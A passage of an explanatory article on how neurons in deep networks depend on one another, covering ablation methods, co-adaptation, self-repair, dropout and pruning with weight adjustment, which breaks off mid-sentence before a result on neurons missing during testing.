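# How neurons in deep networks depend on one another, and what this means for explaining them one at a time

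## Neurons, ablation and three kinds of compensation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small computing elements, called neurons or units, that together turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A training procedure sets the numbers inside the network. It starts from random values, then compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The trained network may work very well, but the procedure doesn't explain how it works. The field of interpretability tries to explain this, and an obvious way to begin is to take one neuron at a time, find out what makes it respond, and label it.

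Training adjusts all the neurons together to reduce a shared error, so what each neuron ends up doing depends on what the others were doing during training.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

h = φ(w·x + b)

The output h, a single number, is the neuron's activation. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which returns its argument if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One can picture a ReLU neuron as a detector whose weights pick out a direction in input space. Its activation grows as the input points further in that direction, and the bias sets the threshold. The nonlinearity is essential because without it, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

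In convolutional networks, the classic design for images, each neuron's weights cover only a small patch, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. This produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that shows where one pattern occurs. Because the whole grid shares one set of weights, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) count the map as one "unit" and remove it as a whole in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*.

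Current language models such as Llama and OLMo use a more complicated neuron, with two sets of input weights instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the formula for what a single gated neuron contributes. In slightly simpler letters it is

Swish(g·x) × (p·x) × v

Here g is the gate vector, p the up-projection vector and v the output vector. The first two factors are numbers, and their product is the activation. Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero when z is negative. The third factor, v, is a vector that stays fixed after training. The input determines how much of v the neuron adds and with which sign, but not the direction of v. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is one that researchers add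 to a model's internal state to change its behaviour in a particular way.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation matters because the neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add it or stay silent. Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector v lies close to the model's direction for the word "again". In 67.7 percent of cases the gate value was positive and the up-projection value negative, so the neuron lowered the model's score for "again". Both values were negative about 17 percent of the time. Swish then gives a slightly negative number, which becomes positive when multiplied by the negative up-projection value, so the neuron raised the score for "again". These cases made sense of the neuron, because they occurred where "again" was a plausible next word. Researchers usually label a neuron from a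 list of the texts on which it fires most strongly, and such a list would have missed this pattern.

### Where neurons sit in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads, and each head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on every position separately, and this is where the neurons are. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it, so that after layer i the vector at a given position is

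r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

where a_i is the output of the attention block, m_i that of the MLP block, and r_0 the vector for the token itself. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In their vocabulary a component "reads from" the stream when it takes the current sum as input and "writes to" it when it adds its own output.

According to the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue of experiments on single neurons, the mid-sized model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 MLP neurons in each, or 442,368 in all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the activations inside the MLP block from the entries of the block's output. Only the activations are neurons in the sense of the formulas above. The nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which makes it a distinct unit, unlike an output entry, which is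 a sum over thousands of neurons.

All components write to one shared sum, so a neuron's input already contains what earlier components wrote. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. Some neurons detect a direction in the stream and add more of it, while others subtract it. In all 12 models, neurons in the early and middle layers tended to add and those in the late layers tended to subtract. The comparison uses only weights, so it cannot show which components' contributions a given late neuron reduces. But a neuron that removes something from the stream is hard to explain without knowing what put it there.

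After the last layer, L, the model normalises the final vector and converts it into scores. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this step, for a model of the Chinchilla family, as

logits = RMSNorm(r_L) W_U

RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which cancels its overall size, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The unembedding matrix W_U then gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Since r_L is a sum, we can split any logit into contributions from each component if we hold the RMSNorm divisor fixed. Actually removing a component also changes the divisor, which rescales every other component's contribution.

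### Switching a component off

To find out what a component does, researchers remove it and see what changes. They call this ablation. They run the network on an input, replace the component's output with another value, and let everything after it run as usual, without changing the weights.

Ablation replaces a component's value with another, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set of inputs, a typical value that carries no information about the current input. Resample ablation uses the component's value on a different input, so later layers receive a value the component can produce, but with information about the wrong input.

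Zero is often a poor replacement for a component's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect 0 to be a neutral value. If a component almost never outputs 0, then a 0 is a strong and unusual signal to whatever reads it, which *Circuit Breaking* (2023) gives as a reason to use the mean instead. In a transformer, this signal enters the shared stream, so zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation forced its method to keep more components than mean ablation did.

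In image networks, by contrast, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its mean did more damage than fixing it at zero, so they used zero throughout. A likely reason is that their networks used ReLU. A ReLU unit outputs exactly 0 on many inputs, so later layers often receive that value, but they may never receive a constant small positive one. Resampling, however, is noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied a good deal from one replacement to the next.

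*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates two effects that these methods mix together. An ablation withholds information, which is what the researcher wants, but it may also feed false information to later layers, which the paper calls spoofing. It proposes replacing the neuron's value with whichever constant harms the network least, on the reasoning that any remaining damage comes mainly from the missing information. With the ordinary variants, a neuron's measured importance always depends partly on the replacement value.

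### Three things that "compensation" can mean

Researchers often say that one part of a network compensates for another. They can mean three different things by it, and a network with two neurons is enough to tell them apart. Let the input x be a positive number and let the correct output be x itself. Neuron A reads the input. Neuron B reads the input and also, through a weight k, the output of A:

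A = ReLU(x)

B = ReLU(x + kA)

y = rA + sB

Suppose first that k = 0, so the two neurons are not linked. Both then output x, and y = (r + s)x, which is correct whenever r + s = 1. Suppose also that training adjusts only r and s, starting from r = 1.5 and s = 0, so that A alone overshoots by 0.5x. The squared error ½(y − x)² has the same slope with respect to both weights, (r + s − 1)x². Training therefore lowers both by the same amount and stops at r = 1.25 and s = −0.25. B now subtracts a quarter of the input because A adds too much. If B had trained without A, its output weight would have gone to +1. This is an example of co-adaptation, in which neurons come to rely on particular other neurons during training. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, began as an attempt to prevent co-adaptation.

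Deleting A from the trained network changes the output to −0.25x, which is worse than an output of zero. If training resumes with B alone, s rises from −0.25 to 1 and the output is correct again. This is recovery, in which a network regains a function lost to a removal by changing its remaining weights. B's output weight had to change sign, so the repaired network's success is not evidence that B was performing A's function, or was a backup for it, before the removal.

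In the last case, k = −1 and r = s = 1. Neuron A still outputs x, and B now outputs ReLU(x − x) = 0, so y = x. If we overwrite A with 0, B outputs ReLU(x − 0) = x, so y is still x, though no weight has changed. This is self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one within a single run. McGrath and colleagues, who use a similar toy model, observed such behaviour in a real language model and named it the Hydra effect. They removed whole attention layers, not neurons, and much of the evidence on self-repair concerns such larger parts. Self-repair is the reason to distinguish a component's direct effect, which is what it adds to a logit by itself, from its total effect, which is the whole change after its removal.

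In this last network, single-neuron methods go wrong for both neurons. B outputs 0 on every ordinary input, so someone who catalogued its activations would call it dead. Zeroing A changes nothing, and neither does zeroing B, so someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Zero both, and the output is 0. The kind of ablation matters as well. Suppose that x is either 1 or 3, equally often, so that the mean of A is 2:

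| What replaces A's output | y when x = 1 | y when x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact network) | 1 | 3 |
| Zero | 1 | 3 |
| Mean (2) | 2 | 3 |
| Resampled from the other input | 3 | 3 |

B can make up a shortfall in the output, but it cannot remove an excess, because it is a ReLU neuron with a positive output weight. A therefore looks useless under zero ablation, and under the other two kinds of ablation it looks important only for small inputs.

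Evidence for one kind of compensation is not evidence for another. A network that regains its accuracy after further training may have no self-repair, and neurons that depended closely on each other during training may fail together when one is removed.

### The question

If a neuron's role depends on other neurons, a description of that neuron alone can be accurate but incomplete. In the example with k = 0, "B responds to x and lowers the output" is true and would help predict what B will do. But it leaves out why B does this and what B would do if A were different.

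In 2026 researchers disagreed sharply about how much this matters in practice. Many had given up on single neurons, largely because of superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions. Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was a misreading and that most neurons can be understood one at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) with answers to three older objections in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) published a rebuttal, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which disputed part of the evidence and promised a test of another part. Both sides agree that neurons depend on one another. Tigges and colleagues themselves work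 out what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output.

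## How training makes neurons correct one another's errors

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates for each weight which change would lower the network's error if the other weights stayed the same. Each neuron therefore learns to do whatever lowers the error given what the other neurons currently do, including their mistakes.

### Two neurons and one error

Take an output y that depends on two neurons with activations h1 and h2, and a squared loss L against a target t:

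y = w1·h1 + w2·h2

L = ½(y − t)²

The slope of the loss with respect to the second weight is

∂L/∂w2 = (w1·h1 + w2·h2 − t) · h2

The bracket is the error of the whole network. The slope is zero when w2·h2 = t − w1·h1, so training moves neuron 2's contribution towards the difference between the target and neuron 1's contribution. Suppose both activations and the target are 1, and w1 is fixed at −1. Training then brings w2 to 2, and the output is −1 + 2 = 1, which is correct. Neuron 1 pushes the output in the wrong direction, but removing it changes the output to 2, which is wrong by 1. An ablation would therefore make neuron 1 look useful, although it only offsets a correction that neuron 2 learned because of it.

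Weights are rarely stuck in practice, but two weights that are both free to change can also end up opposing each other, as in the previous section's co-adaptation example.

With many training examples, w2 settles where the average slope is zero. Writing E for the average over the examples, this gives

w2 = (E[h2·t] − w1·E[h1·h2]) / E[h2²]

Neuron 1 affects the result only through E[h1·h2]. For ReLU neurons, this term is zero if the two are never active on the same input, and it grows as their activity overlaps more. So this kind of dependence through a shared output arises between neurons that fire together. A neuron's input weights also depend on the other neurons, because the gradient for those weights contains the same network-wide error. The error left by the other neurons therefore affects both what a neuron detects and how strongly the network uses it.

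### The co-adaptation account

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) argued that this dependence helps cause overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. A large network can fit a small training set in many ways. In most of them, the paper argued, the neurons are tuned to work together on those particular examples, and a neuron may help only in combination with several specific others. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) traced this to the gradient, which changes each weight to reduce the loss given what all the other neurons are doing. As a result, neurons may come to "fix up the mistakes of the other units".

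The two-neuron example suggests why such a fix might fail on new data. Neuron 2's correction is right only when neuron 1 makes the same mistake it made in training. On an input where neuron 1 behaves differently, the correction introduces an error. Srivastava and colleagues compare a large co-adapted group to a conspiracy in which fifty people must all play their parts. Such a conspiracy is more likely to fail when conditions change than ten conspiracies of five people each.

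### Dropout

Their remedy was to make every neuron's partners unreliable. Dropout works as follows:

1. For each training example, keep each neuron with probability p and set the outputs of the rest to 0. Srivastava and colleagues typically used p = 0.5 for hidden neurons and kept a larger share of the inputs.
2. Run the example through this thinned network and compute the gradient on it alone. The weights of absent neurons receive a gradient of zero.
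3. Update the weights, and draw a new random selection for the next example.
4. After training, use all the neurons but multiply their outgoing weights by p, so that the next layer receives the same input on average as before. An equivalent version divides the surviving activations by p during training and leaves the weights alone afterwards.

Ablation also sets neurons to 0, but only after training, when the others can no longer adapt to the loss.

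A network with n neurons has 2^n thinned versions that share weights, so dropout also resembles training a vast number of networks and averaging their predictions. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues used dropout to cut a plain network's errors from 160 to about 130, and to about 110 when they also dropped a fifth of the pixels. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, dropout lowered the error rate from 48.6 to 42.4 percent.

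For linear regression, Srivastava and colleagues could calculate exactly what dropout does on average. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance that the random dropping adds. Inputs drop out independently, so the variance is a sum with one term for each input. With the factor p absorbed into the weights, training minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + ((1 − p)/p) · Σ s_i²·w_i²

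where X holds the inputs, y the targets, and s_i² is the sum of the squared values of input i over the data. This is ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights, except that each penalty scales with the size of the corresponding input.

For the two neurons above, with p = 0.5, the quantity to minimise is (w1 + w2 − 1)² + w1² + w2². The weights −1 and 2 give a perfect output but have a penalty of 5, while 0.5 and 0.5 give the same output with a penalty of 0.5. If both weights are free, they end at 1/3 each, wherever they started. If w1 is fixed at −1, w2 now settles at 1 instead of 2. Removing neuron 1 then leaves the correct output of 1, but the intact network outputs 0. Dropout has made neuron 2 more independent but worsened the network's fit.

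In a linear model, an ordinary ridge penalty would also discourage large opposing weights, so dropout has no special effect on co-adaptation there. In deep networks, dropout has an effect beyond the penalty's. With the same architecture on MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues measured an error of 1.62 percent with the penalty alone and 1.25 percent with dropout added.

### What dropout does to individual neurons

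To see co-adaptation directly, Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on the MNIST digits. Each had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, and only one used dropout, with p = 0.5. Both reconstructed test images about equally well. In pictures of their input weights, single neurons in the dropout network seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image, while those in the other network did not seem to detect anything meaningful. The dropout network was also sparser, with an average activation of about 0.7, compared with 2.0 without dropout. Hinton and colleagues had reported a similar contrast between classifiers, which learned stroke-like features with dropout and features that were hard to interpret without it.

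This result is important for explaining single neurons because it shows that two networks can do the same job about equally well but differ in whether their neurons make sense alone. It is weaker evidence about co-adaptation. The researchers judged the pictures by eye, and the cleaner look might come from sparser activations rather than greater independence between neurons. The two networks also had similar reconstruction errors, so the comparison cannot show that breaking up co-adaptation reduces overfitting.

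Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) came closer to testing the mechanism in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*. They tested a variant that drops neurons at random exactly as dropout does, but updates each thinned network (the network left after the drop) to reduce the error of all thinned networks' averaged prediction instead of its own error. This allows a thinned network to learn to correct the others' errors. The variant gave no discernible gain over ordinary training, so random noise is not enough. The benefit of dropout seems to require each thinned network to get the answer right by itself. The co-adaptation account predicts this result, although it also fits the view of dropout as an average over many networks.

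They also trained 360 separate networks, each with its own fixed selection of neurons, and averaged their predictions. The combined networks had an error of 1.66 percent, compared with 1.06 percent for one network trained with dropout. Sharing each neuron among many thinned networks therefore seems to help, though the comparison favoured dropout because they had tuned the training settings for it.

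Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, found a different kind of harmful dependence in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A "student" network with two hidden neurons learns from noisy labels produced by a "teacher" with one. Each student neuron's weight vector splits into two parts,

w_i = R_i·w* + n_i

where w* is the teacher's weight vector, R_i measures how much of it neuron i has learned, and n_i is noise at right angles to it. Without dropout, the two neurons train on the same examples at the same moments and pick up much the same noise, so n_1 and n_2 point in similar directions and their errors add up. With dropout each neuron trains alone part of the time, the two noise vectors become less alike, and they partly cancel in the output. Each neuron also learns less of the teacher's vector, because it receives fewer updates, but the network as a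 whole does better.

The neurons in this model share errors instead of correcting them, so "co-adaptation" refers to at least two things that dropout may reduce. In the theory, the best dropout rate is close to zero when the labels contain no noise. In a version with as many student neurons as teacher neurons, too much dropout prevents the student neurons from specialising, and each continues to resemble all the teacher neurons equally, so dropout can make single neurons harder to label as well as easier. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025), which builds on the same model, treats the choice of dropout rate during training as a balance between learning the signal and keeping the noise in different neurons uncorrelated.

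The timing of dropout also matters on the older account. Morerio, Cavazza and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Curriculum Dropout* that random starting weights are statistically independent, so harmful co-adaptation can only build up later. They therefore began training without dropout and phased it in. This often worked better than a constant dropout rate, and otherwise about as well. They also argued that some co-adaptation is useful, because groups of neurons that fire together can detect faces or wheels.

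Recent theory casts doubt on whether the original explanation applies to very wide networks. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, call the co-adaptation intuition "hypothetical". They studied networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron's share of the output shrinks as the layer widens. In the limit of infinite width, the penalty that dropout adds survives only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/width, which makes training too slow to be practical. At larger learning rates, dropout amounts to computing the gradient on the full network, then randomly skipping some neurons' updates. Each updated neuron therefore responds to the full network's error, as it would without dropout. In that limit, dropout would not make a neuron's partners unreliable as Srivastava and colleagues described. Whether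 this also holds for deep networks is an open question.

### Dropout can create dependence

Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, showed that dropout can itself make weights depend on one another. They studied a simple task in which the target is 1 when all inputs are 1, and 0 when all inputs are 0. A network can solve it with only positive weights by summing the inputs and scaling the result. But they proved that if the network is wide enough and has either two inputs or more than 18, every set of weights that minimises the expected error under dropout includes negative ones.

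The reason is that dropout also removes inputs, so a plain sum varies with the number that happen to survive. Negative weights can cancel this variation. With two inputs, let one hidden neuron compute ReLU(x1) and another ReLU(x2 − x1). When both inputs are 1 and p = 0.5, surviving inputs count double, and the totals are:

| Inputs that survive | x1 + x2 | ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1) |
|---|---|---|
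| Both | 4 | 2 |
| Only x1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only x2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The second total is the same whenever anything survives dropout. Helmbold and Long's proof uses many copies of this arrangement. With two inputs, the expected squared error under dropout approaches 1/10, while no network with only non-negative weights can get below 1/8.

The second hidden neuron has the same form as backup neuron B in the previous section's self-repair example. It is inactive while x1 is present and takes over when x1 is missing.

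The proof concerns the best possible weights, which training may not find, so Helmbold and Long also ran a simulation. They trained 1,000 pairs of networks with five inputs. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights, but only one used dropout. The dropout network ended with more negative weights in 584 pairs, fewer in 338, and the same number in 78. Dropout networks thus tended to have more negative weights, but far from always, and Helmbold and Long concluded that the relationship between dropout and co-adaptation "is not a simple one".

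A network can also survive dropout by storing the same information in several neurons. Morcos and colleagues argued that a network that has merely memorised its training examples could do this, with just enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used in training. For example, if each neuron drops out with probability 0.1, two copies disappear together only 1 percent of the time. Such a network would still collapse if a larger share of its neurons were removed. Srivastava and colleagues had considered copying and thought it unlikely, reasoning that repetition is a poor way to protect a message against noise.

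Morcos and colleagues tested the argument by training networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some with the true labels and some with random labels that a network can only memorise. They then removed growing numbers of neurons and measured accuracy on the training examples. All the networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of neurons removed exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust whatever their dropout rate, so their robustness beyond that point seems to come from having learned a real pattern rather than from dropout. These results are consistent with the copying argument, although Morcos and colleagues did not measure copies in this experiment.

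In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) studied tiny networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. They distinguished redundant information, which is available from each of several neurons separately, from synergistic information, which is available only from several neurons taken together. Dropout increased redundancy between hidden neurons in both of the tasks they used, which were copying the first of two binary inputs and XOR, which means outputting whether the two inputs differ.

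In the copying task, networks trained with dropout could lose over half their neurons before performance suffered. In the XOR task, removing the neurons with the most synergistic information quickly ruined performance, even after training with dropout. XOR requires combining both inputs, because neither alone gives any information about the answer. Dropout can therefore add spare copies without making every neuron meaningful by itself, and descriptions of single neurons cannot capture information that only a combination carries.

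### Cutting a network between its layers

Neurons in one layer also adapt to those in the next. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues found evidence of this in a control experiment for *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), which studied how well the lower layers of one image network would work in another.

They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on one half, where it classified 62.5 percent of test images correctly. They then copied its first n layers into a new network, kept their weights fixed, gave the layers above new random weights, and trained those upper layers on the same half of the data. They repeated this for every n from 1 to 7. Upper-layer weights that would match the original network's accuracy had to exist, since the original network had used them with the same lower layers, so training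 only had to find those weights or others as good.

With one or two frozen layers, the new network was as accurate as the original. Accuracy fell with three to six frozen layers, most at four and five and only slightly at six. It was also close to the original level at seven, where little remained to relearn. When the copied layers could also go on learning, the drop disappeared. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the original network had contained "fragile co-adapted features" on successive layers. Gradient descent had found these features while training the lower and upper layers together, but could not find them again by training the upper layers alone.

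The control also helped separate two causes of the accuracy loss in the main experiment, in which the frozen layers came from a network trained on the other half of the classes. When the network was cut at layers three to five, most of the loss came from separating neurons that had trained together. The frozen layers' specialisation for their old task was the larger cause only at layers six and seven.

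The evidence is indirect, however. The upper layers were hard to retrain on top of fixed lower ones, but the experiments did not identify which neurons relied on which, and a more general training difficulty might produce the same pattern. The experiments also used few networks, because each took nine and a half days to train. If the explanation is right, a description of what a middle-layer neuron detects covers only part of its role, because the layer above learned to use it in a particular way.

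### Language models mostly do without dropout

Large language models are now rarely pretrained with dropout, mainly because they are usually trained on each piece of text only once, which leaves little opportunity to overfit. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline. The dropout rate was 0.5 in the first experiments, 0.3 in the original transformer, and 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The developers of models such as LLaMA report no dropout.

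Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout would still help by training BERT and two sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35 percent of training also made the models worse than using none. Dropout can still be useful when data are scarce. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) found that it remained effective against overfitting in language models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

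Most large language models are trained without any method meant to discourage neurons from relying on particular other neurons. This doesn't necessarily harm performance, because the training text is so varied that a correction one neuron makes for another may also work on new text. Even then, the correcting neuron's role depends on the neuron it corrects, so explaining it alone would leave out part of what it does.

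Training without dropout might still help interpretability by making stored facts easier to edit. Liu and colleagues tried two methods of changing individual facts in BERT. One succeeded more often when the model had trained without dropout, and the other showed no clear difference. They suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit must change more places. They did not look for these copies, but their explanation is consistent with the redundancy that Proca and colleagues measured. Leaving out dropout does not rule out backups, though, since McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a language model trained without it.

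## How the remaining neurons adjust after some are removed

Pruning a network means permanently deleting some of its weights or neurons, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. The remaining weights were trained alongside the deleted parts, so their values no longer suit the smaller network. Engineers can adjust them with a formula or by further training. How much the network recovers depends largely on how well the remaining neurons can replace the deleted ones.

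### The best adjustment after a deletion

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), worked out how the other weights should change after the deletion of a single weight. They started from a network that training has brought to a minimum of its loss E. The slope there is zero, so if the weights change by small amounts, collected in a vector δ, the loss rises by about

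ΔE = ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its diagonal entries give the curvature of the loss when one weight changes alone. The other entries measure how much the effect of changing one weight depends on changes in another.

Deleting weight q means that δ_q = −w_q. The other entries of δ are free, and the best choice makes ΔE as small as possible. To find it, add the constraint with a multiplier λ, giving ½δᵀHδ + λ(δ_q + w_q), and set the derivative to zero:

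Hδ + λe_q = 0, so δ = −λH⁻¹e_q

Here e_q is a vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. Since entry q of δ must equal −w_q, λ is w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq, and therefore

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

ΔE = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

The first formula gives the change to every weight, and the second gives the damage that remains after the adjustment. Hassibi and Stork called the method Optimal Brain Surgeon. An earlier method, Optimal Brain Damage, assumed that H is diagonal. Under that assumption, the first formula does not change the surviving weights. Hassibi and Stork were surprised to find large off-diagonal entries in H in every problem they tried.

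### Two overlapping neurons

Take two neurons whose activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Both have an output weight of 1, and the target is the sum of the two activations, so the intact network makes no errors. With the squared loss from the previous section, H contains the average products of the activations:

H = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

H⁻¹ = (1/0.19) · [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1]

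When the first weight is deleted, the formula gives an adjustment of +0.9 to the second, bringing it to 1.9, and the loss rises to 0.19/2 = 0.095. Without the adjustment, the loss would rise to 0.5. Retraining the second weight would also bring it to 1.9, because the loss in this example is exactly quadratic. In a deep network, the formula is only approximate and holds only for small changes.

For a correlation of ρ, the surviving weight becomes 1 + ρ and the loss (1 − ρ²)/2:

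| Correlation | Surviving weight | Loss without adjustment | Loss with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 1 (limit) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The more strongly two neurons are correlated, the more completely one can replace the other. The correlation has to be high, though, since at 0.5, three quarters of the damage from removing one of them remains.

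Deleting one neuron also makes the other more important. In the intact network, deleting either neuron raises the loss by 0.095 after the other adjusts. Deleting the remaining neuron then raises the loss by a further ½ × 1.9² = 1.805, or 19 times as much. A neuron's importance therefore depends on which other neurons are present and whether they can adjust.

### Pruning language models

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute. SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh introduced in 2023, made the idea practical by treating each weight matrix as a separate problem. It ignores the model's final loss and tries to keep the output of each matrix the same on a small sample of text:

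minimise ‖XW − XŴ‖²

X holds the inputs to the matrix, W the original weights, and Ŵ the pruned weights. Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian of this problem is XᵀX, which contains the products of the inputs, as H did for the two neurons. *ROSE* (2026) describes how SparseGPT works through the matrix in a fixed left-to-right order. SparseGPT makes only approximate corrections.

*OPTIMA* (Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the best values for all the surviving weights at once. To isolate the effect of this adjustment, one comparison removed the same half of the weights from two copies of each model and adjusted the surviving weights in only one copy. The weights to remove were chosen by Wanda, a method that deletes weights with a small product of weight size and typical input and leaves the others unchanged. The models were compared on perplexity, which is roughly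 the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. For Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity rose from 9.75 to 23.51 without the adjustment and to 18.84 with it. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 5.84 to 9.64 without the adjustment and to 9.37 with it. The adjustment undid about a third of the damage in the small model but only 7 percent in the larger one.

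Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *COEC*, removed whole MLP neurons and groups of attention heads rather than individual weights. They removed 30 percent of them in every layer, then adjusted the output weights of the rest. With the same parts missing, the adjustment lowered the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B from 14.35 to 10.89, and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 13.90 to 9.64. Their method only rotates the surviving weight matrix and rescales its main directions, which preserves much of its original structure. They chose this over plain least squares, which tends to overfit a small sample (here 128 stretches of text).

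Part of the damage from removing neurons is a shift in the average output, which a constant can repair. *SARATHI* (Behera, Singh and colleagues, 2026) chose neurons for removal by their weights alone and then applied the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to the remaining neurons. With 40 percent of the neurons removed from OPT-2.7B, an older model, perplexity reached 2,082. Adding the missing average back to each layer as a constant, which in effect replaces zero ablation with mean ablation, lowered perplexity to 18.98.

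A constant correction cannot replace a contribution that varies with the input. Yu and colleagues compared their adjustment with a constant correction on six models. The constant correction gave lower perplexity on five of the models when 10 or 20 percent of the parts were removed, but their adjustment was better on all six when 30 percent were removed.

### When further training restores a damaged network

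If pruning removes most of a network, a one-off correction fails and only further training helps. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, compared the options on Llama 2 7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 before pruning:

| Weights removed | No adjustment (Wanda) | One-off correction (SparseGPT) | One cut (Wanda), then full retraining | Gradual cuts with training in between |
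|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,477 | 1,369 | 31.3 | 21.0 |
| 95% | 9,558 | 5,075 | 69.5 | 28.6 |
| 99% | 124,000 | 15,100 | 195.8 | 46.1 |

The gradual method, called ETAPS, makes 32 cuts and trains a small set of the surviving weights after each. Both the gradual cuts and the training matter when 90 percent of the weights are removed. Perplexity was 34.2 with a single cut and the same amount of training, and 463 with gradual cuts and no training. Four cuts gave most of the benefit. When half of the weights were removed, a single cut did about as well as many. These figures come from single runs, but the differences at high sparsity are large. They also fit the derivation above, in which compensation works best for small changes.

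The weights that pruning leaves in place limit how much retraining can restore. After the removal of 99 percent of the weights, one retraining method reached a perplexity of 160 when the network had been pruned with Wanda and 92 when it had been pruned with SparseGPT. Hassibi and Stork had already found an extreme case in a network with nine weights that computed XOR. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one that Optimal Brain Damage selected, left an error that no further training could remove. Their own method deleted a different weight, adjusted the others, and had zero error without retraining. A network this small has few spare weights, so deleting the wrong one can leave it unable to represent XOR.

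Recovery also depends on which weights can change. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) describes a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, with one pathway switched off. Retraining only the output weights restored part of the network's accuracy on one task. On another, accuracy mostly stayed near chance, apparently because the remaining activations no longer carried the necessary information in a form that new output weights could use.

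Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, studied how training affects a network's ability to withstand the loss of neurons. They trained small networks on MNIST digits with one dropout rate and tested them with another, so random neurons were also missing during testing. They did this with 10,000 to 60,000 training images and fitted the test loss to a power law, N^α, where N is the number of images. A negative α means that more data lowers the loss.

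With 70 percent of the hidden neurons missing during testing, the outcome depended on the dropout rate in training:

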